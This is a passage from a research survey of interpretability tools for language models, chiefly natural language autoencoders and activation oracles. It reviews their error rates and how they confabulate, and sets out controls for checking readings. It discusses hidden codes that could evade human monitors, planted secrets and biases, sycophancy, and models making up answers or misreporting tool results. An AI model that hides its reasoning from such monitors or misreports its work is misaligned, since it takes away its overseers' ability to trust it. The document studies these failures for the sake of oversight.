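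The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows as training continues. The descriptions also became more informative about facts that the researchers could check, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy with the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two but did best on four of the five tests, so the FVE is a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

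### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

False text can help the reconstructor as long as it distinguishes one activation from another. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "Aristotle" whenever an activation represented Plato, and vice versa. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap, and the FVE would not change. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any consistent relabelling that the reconstructor can undo leaves every reconstruction score the same, so no such score can guarantee that a person who reads the description will learn the truth.

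False details can also survive because they make little difference to the score. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed one specific claim at a time. Only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made the reconstruction worse, though this is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. But the reconstructions stayed accurate when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that they depend more on the general subject of the text than on particular facts.

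Denamganaï tested how well monitors could use the descriptions to pick out the true account of a conversation from several candidates. A score of 0% meant doing no better than with shuffled evidence, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. Monitors for Qwen2.5-7B scored 58% to 74% when the false candidates described other conversations. When the false candidates were copies of the true account with one or two claims altered, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. The same language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

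An NLA can also score well by copying the original text into its description, because the reconstructor could process the copy and end up with nearly the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their descriptions sometimes quote the text but cannot repeat all of it, since they are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. However, quoting a few words may be enough to score well. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. For comparison, their NLA that reads 12 positions at once reached about 0.8 and quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, while their ordinary NLA quoted 2.8.

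Because the verbalizer is a language model, it may also supply an answer itself, as Chalnev warns for maths problems.

### How often descriptions are wrong

A confabulation is a fluent statement by a reader that nothing in the activation supports. Since the contents of an activation are unknown, researchers usually check the reader's claims about the input text instead. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, a description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the input.

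Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the checkable claims in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. Claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about other details 24%. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the text did not mention.

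Two signs suggest that a claim is true. The first is repetition. When the NLA was run on the last 10 tokens of each text, claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. The second is how much deleting the claim hurts the reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones. This second sign is too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true.

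The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even though true claims help reconstruction more. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. This measure compares each claim only with the text before the activation, so a correct statement about what the model expects next may count as unsupported.

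Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly says it is horizontal. The description rules out half the possibilities but earns no extra reward, because left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" rules out "up" and so improves the reconstruction.

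The table compares NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained with each reward. The classification questions test what a language model can learn about the text from the descriptions alone.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, usual reward | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, usual reward | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
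| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false claims and keeps nearly all the useful information, but most of its claims still lack support in the text.

### Tests for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code that people can't interpret. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

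Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for subtler codes in their finished NLAs by altering the descriptions and measuring how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French would destroy information hidden in the choice of words, and shuffling the bullet points would destroy information hidden in their order. All three changes caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions caused larger drops, but these edits also remove ordinary information. They conclude that there is little evidence of hidden codes, though they think enough training would probably produce them.

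These tests cannot detect a code like the Plato and Aristotle swap, because translating a false claim into French doesn't change the claim. Dingeto looked for such codes in small NLAs trained on artificial texts, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

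Denamganaï applied a similar test to two of the released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor from another family of NLAs did as well as the original, so there was no sign of a private code. For Gemma-3-12B, the original reconstructor did better with its partner's descriptions, which suggests that the pair had developed some conventions of their own. Such conventions do not explain why monitors had trouble telling true accounts from slightly altered ones, because the monitors had the same trouble with Qwen.

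### Biases planted in the warm start

The warm start trains the verbalizer on another model's guesses, which could leave that model's biases in the descriptions. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the training.

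They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, which should be harder to remove. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. At the end, only 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it. This is probably because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and words about Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor.

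Falsehoods were much harder to remove. When Claude wrote deliberately false summaries, the resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. A judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, which had scored 21% just after the warm start. Unlike the Carthage sentence, the false summaries varied with the text, so they could still help to identify an activation. They also usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction. These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and the claims of the Opus 4.6 NLA were right far more often. Still, the experiments show that an NLA whose claims are almost always false can have nearly the same FVE as one whose claims are sometimes true.

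### Scores that fall with more training

Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble the questions an auditor might ask. They trained their standard NLA on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations of reinforcement learning.

One group of tests covers things that Qwen can't reliably report when asked: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that gave the answer away. They then used 32 wordings to ask Qwen for the answer, giving it either the document or NLA descriptions of its activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so a more capable model could find the information in the text.

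In another test, Qwen sees 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen answers the last question wrongly, a judge must decide from an NLA description whether the square was the cause. Running Qwen again without this misleading hint shows whether it was. The test includes 438 cases where the hint caused the wrong answer and 438 where it did not.

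In a third test, Qwen has to look up a fact, but a necessary tool is broken. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which Qwen made up the answer without admitting it, and checked whether the descriptions indicated that the information was false. Only about 1% of honest transcripts produced false alarms. The results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

They also tried four changes to the method:

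- The verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers, although the reconstructor still has to rebuild only layer 24.
- It also receives a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions.
- For 50 extra iterations at the end, a judge rewards claims that are verifiably true and penalises false ones.
- The NLA trains partly on averages over windows of 4 to 256 tokens, so that one description can cover a longer passage.

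An NLA with the first three changes beat the standard one on most tests, and a larger share of its claims about the text were accurate. The reward for true claims has to be limited to a short part of training, because when Bazzani and Mossing used it throughout, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vaguer.

Averaging over windows strengthens the signs of a made-up answer, which appear throughout the false passage, as long as the window stays within that passage. It dilutes a secret word that a model has been trained to withhold, because the word shows up mostly at the start of the model's reply.

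Every score rose in the first 100 iterations, but the descriptions then became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that other content displaces this information because it does little for reconstruction. Anyone training an NLA for a particular purpose should therefore test it for that purpose during training, not just choose the version with the highest FVE.

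Neither longer training nor the changes to the method improved results on the hint test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Another possible explanation is that the verbalizer leaves out information that the activation does contain. Denamganaï found this in a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, where a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

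### Cost

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Even without counting the warm start, that is more than six times the GPU-hours an oracle for a 70B model took.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. The NLAs for Claude write about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the Republic sentence at one layer would take about 5,500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, which would take more than 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing limit their descriptions to 150 tokens each.

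A user may not need a new NLA for every fine-tuned version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions, though they did not study it carefully. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve fine-tuned models that hint at a secret word without stating it. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so a user who read the descriptions at only one or two positions would probably miss it.

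### Descriptions compared with answers

An NLA's main advantage over an activation oracle is that researchers don't need to know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at first could not explain why. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They have also used NLAs to study how Opus 4.6 plans rhymes and why it misreported a tool's result, and to look for hidden aims and unstated suspicions of being tested.

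An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. If a user asks whether the model thinks the person is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer whatever the activation contains. An NLA that mentions Russian without a prompt is stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by 10%.

However, an NLA's description may leave out what the user wants to know. Chalnev saved activations from Qwen3-8B just before it answered simple sums. For two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the exact answer and contained the correct first digit only 52% of the time. A linear probe at the same position identified that digit every time, so a user who relied on the descriptions could have wrongly concluded that the activation didn't contain it. Chalnev recommends a probe when the question is known in advance. An NLA is more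 useful for finding questions to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it this way and check the resulting ideas with other methods.

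## Checking that a reading comes from the activation

A reader can describe an activation correctly while extracting only information that a person could get from the input text. For example, an oracle that names Plato from the activation at "Republic" may have recovered only the book's title and supplied the author from its own knowledge.

A reader may recover the input text from the activation and infer its answer from that text. This is called text inversion, and oracles are especially likely to do it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples ask for words before or after a position. A reader may also ignore the activation and answer from the question and its own knowledge. In both cases, the answer can be right, but it isn't evidence about what the target model computed.

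### Tests that a reader can pass without activations

Millicent Li and colleagues, in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested readers on six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport. They compared the readers with an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the input text and the question. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the copy and a LatentQA reader both averaged 64%, while untrained readings averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B-Instruct, the copy averaged 68%, the LatentQA reader 61% and untrained readings 27%. A high score on these facts therefore doesn't show that a reader has found anything beyond the text.

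They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. The copy again averaged 64% when the reconstruction used all the activations at layer 15, and about 31% when it used only one. The 31% is somewhat below the score for untrained readings, which count as correct if any of the layers tried gives the answer. Reconstructing the input text and answering from it could therefore account for most of the readers' scores, although the experiment doesn't prove that the readers work this way.

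A more direct test uses facts that the target has learned and the reader has not. Millicent Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, then tested whether readers not trained on those biographies could give each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes. The LatentQA reader got the country right 72% of the time when the attributes matched what the names suggest, but only 3% of the time when the researchers had shuffled the attributes among the people before training the target. The reader's answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, even though this target had learned only the shuffled ones. With made-up names and made-up attributes, every reader scored zero on every attribute, although the target had learned the facts.

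In a final version, only the reader had been trained on the made-up people. The LatentQA reader still gave the "correct" attributes 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have matched by chance, since the reader had learned at most ten values for each attribute, but none can have come from the target.

These experiments used 8B models and earlier kinds of reader. Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles can recover biographical facts that the target learned in fine-tuning, even when the input text doesn't contain them. So a reader can sometimes report information found only in the target, but a user cannot assume that it has done so in a given case.

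### Testing oracles on ordinary reasoning

Early evaluations of activation oracles mainly used models with something planted in them. Jakkli and colleagues tested the released oracles on ordinary Qwen3 models, mostly while Qwen3-32B was reasoning through problems. Across 77 questions about 33 pieces of reasoning, a judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. A typical one was that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem. More specific answers were often wrong. When Qwen was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that Qwen was uncertain about the number of fish in a pond.

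One experiment held the words constant and varied whether the model had all the necessary information. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen 25 problems, each in a complete version and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral phrases from its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle at each phrase whether the model was missing information.

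| Problem given to Qwen | Words at the positions read | Oracle says information is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The oracle reads identical words in the first and last rows, but Qwen lacks information only in the last. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases, so the higher rate in the middle row may reflect the wording rather than Qwen's state. It correctly named the missing fact in at most one case. Another possible explanation is that activations at such neutral words contain little information about the problem. A linear probe could check this.

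The oracle was also poor at detecting sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. On prompts from Scruples, a collection of everyday moral disputes, Qwen reliably changed its answer when a hint revealed the user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the hint. Given the whole response, the oracle separated hinted from unhinted answers with an AUC of 0.60. A linear probe reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. Bauer and colleagues attribute weak results on tasks like this to a habit of answering "No". That habit can explain the 0.60 only if the AUC was calculated from the oracle's answers rather than their probabilities.

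On arithmetic, the oracle's answers did not seem to depend on the problem. Qwen evaluated long expressions without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number Qwen was about to give. The oracle kept answering 10 to one question and usually 12 to another, whether the true answer was −8,369 or 138. Jakkli and colleagues did not check whether the correct number was among the oracle's other likely answers.

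The results on backtracking, when a model stops and reconsiders, were more ambiguous. Jakkli and colleagues selected 2,300 points in Qwen's reasoning where it was about to backtrack for a reason that the preceding text did not make obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. A language model could work out more than half of those from the preceding text, which left about 100 cases, or roughly 5%. In a test on 181 cases, a language model got none right when it saw only the words at the positions the oracle read, and 51 right when it also saw the user's prompt. The oracle was therefore extracting something from the activations, but it could have been recovering earlier text.

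To check, they edited the earlier reasoning in cases the oracle had got right, keeping the words at the probed positions the same. In one case, Qwen had used an algebraic identity to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit", but the phrase "units digit" now appeared just before the position it read. The oracle's answer changed to match the edit in eight of 15 cases, each time repeating a word from just before that position. It gave its old answer in five cases and a wrong new one in two.

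They also asked oracles about topics that Qwen models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracles could detect when Qwen was withholding something, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation did about as well, and sometimes gave more detail. The oracles revealed the censored facts even more readily when they were given no activations. Fine-tuning seems to have weakened the oracles' own censorship, so their answers probably came from their own knowledge.

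The oracles did better on some tasks. When Jakkli and colleagues offered four possible reasons for a shift in reasoning, the oracle chose correctly on 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words at the positions read, a difference of only three questions. The oracle was also much better at recovering the preceding words of a chain of thought, which is the skill that text inversion requires. It scored 0.45 against 0.20 on a measure of word overlap.

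In the clearest success, the researchers steered Qwen by adding a "pirate" direction to its activations, so weakly that its output hardly changed. A language model given the output did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. This sensitivity to steering may also help explain why oracles do well on models with planted secrets, since fine-tuning can have a similar effect to adding a constant direction to the activations.

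### Six controls

Someone with a striking reading can apply the following controls, which run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

1. Give an ordinary copy of the model the full text and the same question. If it does as well as the reader, the reading adds nothing to the text. If it does worse, a more capable model might still succeed, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Bazzani and Mossing's tests. It is therefore worth using two models for this baseline. A copy of the target shows whether the reading goes beyond what the target can report, and the strongest model available shows whether anyone needs the reading.

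2. Run the reader with no activation, and then with one from an unrelated text. An answer that stays the same comes from the question or from the reader's own knowledge. An answer that changes could still be text inversion, because the unrelated activation reflects different words. Dingeto uses mismatched activations to set the zero point for reconstruction scores. If mismatched pairs have an average similarity of 0.5, a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

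3. Compare activations at identical words when the model's state should differ, as in the missing-information test. If the readings differ correctly, those words cannot be the explanation, but earlier text might be, because attention can carry it forward. Comparing different fine-tuned models on the same text removes this possibility too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with versions of a model trained to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". Given the same prompts, the descriptions contained a version's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's knowledge can explain this, since both were the same throughout. It remains open whether readers do as well when nobody has planted a secret.

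4. Change an earlier step in the reasoning and keep the words at the position read. The reading should change to match. It is important to confirm that the model's behaviour changed for the intended reason, because many of the edits Jakkli and colleagues tried made Qwen stop backtracking or backtrack over something else. The edit should also put no telltale words near the position. Even then, the reader may be recovering the edited text from further back.

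5. Rephrase the question and reverse the order of any options. This exposes answers that depend on the wording, like the 10 and the 12 in the arithmetic test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts "evaluation or in deployment" to an oracle in both orders and averages the results, to cancel any preference for the option mentioned last. An oracle can still give the same wrong answer to every wording, so consistency is not proof. (The section on recovering hidden knowledge covers other ways to judge how much confidence an answer deserves.)

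6. Use the reading to predict how a change to the activation will affect the model's behaviour, and then make the change. With an NLA, one can edit the description $z$ to get $z'$, convert both back into activations, and steer the target with the difference:

$$d = \mathrm{AR}(z') - \mathrm{AR}(z)$$

If $z$ mentions Plato and $z'$ mentions Dante, adding $d$ to the activation for the Republic sentence should make "Florence" more likely. Of the six checks, only this one tests whether the model uses the information.

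Steering needs its own control, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. *VERS* (2026) edits descriptions of a reasoning model's activations to change how often it doubts itself, and compares the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. Without steering, the model's next paragraph began with doubt 96.5% of the time at points just before a paragraph starting "Wait", and 8.8% of the time at other points. At higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so the test uses a low strength. A null result is then hard to interpret, because the push may have been too weak.

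### Identifying a state and explaining it

Even a reading that passes the first five controls may be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises its role. In their example, the first part is that the state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'", and the second is that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish these versions because they predict different behaviour.

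Šekrst and Geld cite as evidence the claim-deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which even false claims helped the reconstruction more if they were related to the text. Šekrst and Geld infer that claims raise the score more when they are closer to the text's subject, and that true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's processing.

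One objection is that words about a state's role can affect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers in a simple game were penalised instead of rewarded. The reconstruction changed, and steering with the difference changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering, not the reconstruction score, tested the claim. They also doubt that the steering showed a belief about the reward. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may have responded as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. Steering can show that a state affects behaviour without showing whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give certain answers.

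This argument is mostly philosophical, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Would this change your answer?* that readings rarely explain behaviour. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters to a and b, it did so in only one of 30, so the original names had caused the mistake.

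Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five uses of an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B, and replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results. The tools changed some predictions, but the misleading readings offset the helpful ones. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit targeted. However, among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

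The result shows that knowing what a model represents near a behaviour is a poor guide to what causes that behaviour, at least for a predictor that can already read the transcript. Readings may still be useful, because the predictors were not allowed to steer the models, and the same kinds of tool have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers planted by fine-tuning.

Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the identifying and characterising parts of a reading separately, and marking the characterisations as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervention. They would accept untested characterisations with an error rate for exploratory work, but want the test done first for audits. They suggest using the error rate for checkable claims about the text as a minimum for the error rate of claims about processing. This is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has measured the error rate for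 claims about processing, and it may not be higher than the rate for claims about the text.

### Showing the recovered text

If readers recover the source text anyway, another option is to have them output it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits reading into two stages. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the source text from a single activation without being given the question. A separate model then answers the question using only the reconstruction. When an answer is wrong, a user can see whether the reconstruction lacked the necessary information or the second model misused it. Users can't check this with an oracle, because it combines the two steps.

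The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight reconstructions of each training text, and each reconstruction gets a single score for how well it preserves the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. Further training teaches the inverter to prefer high-scoring reconstructions. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its average score for answering questions about gist and detail rose from 0.458 to 0.608. An activation oracle scored 0.423 and a LatentQA reader 0.475. An inverter built on the smaller Qwen3-4B, with an adapter to translate the activations, reached 0.624, so recovering text does not require a copy of the target model. These comparisons may favour the new method because the model that judged the answers also supplied the training rewards.

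The method's output contains fewer invented details, partly because it gives less information. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. It gave an invented patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the three trained readers that answer questions directly. But it recovered the correct name in only 3% of cases, and the other three did so in at most 9%. The extra training also made it worse at some details. For example, its accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any text. More than a quarter of its reconstructions on the main tests consisted largely of repeated phrases.

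The approach is designed to recover what the target model read, not what it worked out. Given an activation from the Republic sentence, a perfect inverter would return the words of the sentence, and the second model would supply "Plato" from its own knowledge. The user would at least see that the name was not in the recovered text. But the inverter is also a language model, so if "Plato" appeared in its reconstruction, the user would still need the other controls to tell whether it came from the target or the inverter.

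## Reading the unstated step of a two-hop question

The question about The Republic comes from TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop questions that Yang and colleagues built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Pepper and colleagues used the set to test their adapter on ordinary activations. The questions suit this test because the researchers know which name to look for.

### Searching every layer and token

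The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reader was the same frozen model with the simple adapter ($\alpha h + b$), trained on Wikipedia topics. The test had five steps:

1. Ask the model each two-hop question and tell it to reply with only a name, guessing if necessary. The prompt includes one example answer, "Ottawa", which shows the format and discourages the model from writing out its reasoning.
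2. Keep the question if the model answers it correctly and can also name the bridge entity when asked for it directly. This left 5,546 questions, or 12% of the set.
3. Pick 500 of these at random and save the activation at every layer and token.
4. Generate ten descriptions of each activation, with some randomness so that they differ.
5. Search the descriptions for the bridge entity's name or an alias. One match anywhere counts as a detection.

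| Method | Detected, all layers and tokens | Detected, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 91.0% | 73.0% |
| Linear probes | 85.6% | 67.0% |
| Adapter trained on feature labels | 66.4% | not reported |
| No adapter | 56.4% | not reported |

The linear probes, one for each layer, choose from a fixed list of entities instead of writing text. They did nearly as well as the adapter. This suggests that much of the information was in the activations, since a linear probe cannot recall facts as a language model can. But the probes map activations into a space where related topics lie close together, so an activation that represents only the book might still land near Plato. The adapter trained on feature labels often named the current token instead of anything more abstract, probably because many of its training labels describe single tokens.

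Individual readings succeeded much less often. The bridge entity appeared in 4.26% of readings with the topic-trained adapter, compared with 0.38% without an adapter. These figures cover only the 280 questions on which both methods succeeded, so the adapter's rate across all 500 is probably lower. Someone who did not already know the answer would also have to pick "Plato" out of everything else in the readings, and the detection rate does not measure whether it would stand out.

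### What pooling does to the figures

Because one match among thousands of readings counts as a detection, very rare accidents could produce a high rate. Take a prompt with 15 tokens. With 32 layers and ten samples, it gives 32 × 15 × 10 = 4,800 readings. Suppose each reading has a 0.05% chance of naming the bridge entity by accident, and that the readings are independent. The probability of at least one match is then

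$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{4800} \approx 0.91$$

Pepper and colleagues generated 3.2 million readings for each method, or 6,400 per prompt. With that many, accidental mentions in 0.038% of readings, or about one in 2,600, would be enough to match the adapter's 91.0%.

The real readings are not independent, however. Without an adapter, the entity appeared in them about 14 times per prompt on average. If those matches had been spread evenly, almost every prompt would have had at least one, but 218 of the 500 had none. Accidental mentions probably cluster too, since "Canada", the bridge entity in the Ottawa example, is likely to come up by chance far more often than "Stevie Wonder". Pooling therefore inflates the detection rate by an unknown amount that differs between entities.

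The results for single layers are better evidence. One layer of the 15-token prompt gives 150 readings. If each had a 0.05% chance of matching by accident, only about 7% of prompts would produce a match. That chance would have to be almost 0.9% to reach 73.0%. Choosing the best of 32 layers after seeing the results raises the share of prompts with a match somewhat, but probably not from 7% to 73.0%.

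Pepper and colleagues report no control with wrong entities, so we can't tell how often the bridge entity appeared in the readings by chance. One could estimate this by searching each prompt's readings for the bridge entity of a different prompt, preferably one of the same kind, such as Dante in place of Plato. The control matters because the adapter tends to name famous subjects even when it has nothing to read. Given a vector of zeros, it described "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". The untrained model does this less, so part of the adapter's lead could come from naming more people and places.

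Readings from tokens before "Republic" could serve as another control. At those tokens the model cannot yet know that the question is about Plato, so any mention of him must be an accident. Pepper and colleagues' charts hide such accidents because they align the prompts at the first token where the detection rate passes 0.1%. With 320 readings per token, a single match is enough to pass that threshold, so an early accident would move the starting point. The sharp onset in the charts is therefore partly a result of this alignment.

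*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tests a method for reading unstated concepts whose names span several tokens. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should infer "black hole" and answer "event horizon". The method uses a lens to find likely first tokens, such as "black", has the model complete them into candidate names, and scores each candidate against the activation. On 2,400 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the right concept ranked in the top ten in at least one layer in a middle range for 44% of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 62% with a variant of it. A random ranking would do so for 0.03%.

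That baseline is easy to beat, because the model proposes the candidates after reading the prompt. Gong and colleagues therefore also kept the candidates fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired prompt that required a different concept. The ranking moved towards the other concept, a shift that the text and the list of candidates cannot explain.

Even a reading that passes these controls may be text inversion, where the reader supplies "Plato" from its own knowledge. The 91.0% is therefore the share of questions for which this search could produce the right name, whether the target or the reader retrieved it.

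### Evidence that models combine facts silently

Other evidence suggests that models infer unstated steps. When they introduced TwoHopFact in 2024, Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2 models on prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They used the logit lens at the end of the song title to measure the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", then repeated the measurement with "Thriller", which someone else sings. In the 7B model, the probability was higher with the right song up to 71% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% expected by chance.

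A model might merely associate the title "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder, so another test kept the title and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". In that test, the original wording gave the higher probability at most 63% of the time. Some of the effect therefore depends on what the prompt asks about the song, and some may come from the title alone.

Yang and colleagues next tested whether the models used the name. They altered the activation to represent the name more strongly and checked whether the predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened about 60% of the time, where chance is again 50%. Both steps succeeded together in about 40% of cases. That is above the 25% expected by chance, but if the steps succeeded independently at rates of 70% and 60%, both would succeed 42% of the time. The averages are therefore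 no evidence that success at one step is linked to success at the other. Results varied widely between kinds of question, and for up to 23% of the 52 kinds, both steps succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger models did better at the first step but not at the second.

A correct answer may also come from a shortcut. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts by deleting parts of the question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they discarded the question for that model, because the model could be guessing a popular answer or associating the song directly with Ono.

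Pepper and colleagues did not filter their questions this way. The Republic question might well fail that filter, since a model could easily complete "The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens". Some correct answers may also have been lucky, because the model was instructed to guess. So for an unknown share of the 500 questions, the model did not need the bridge entity.

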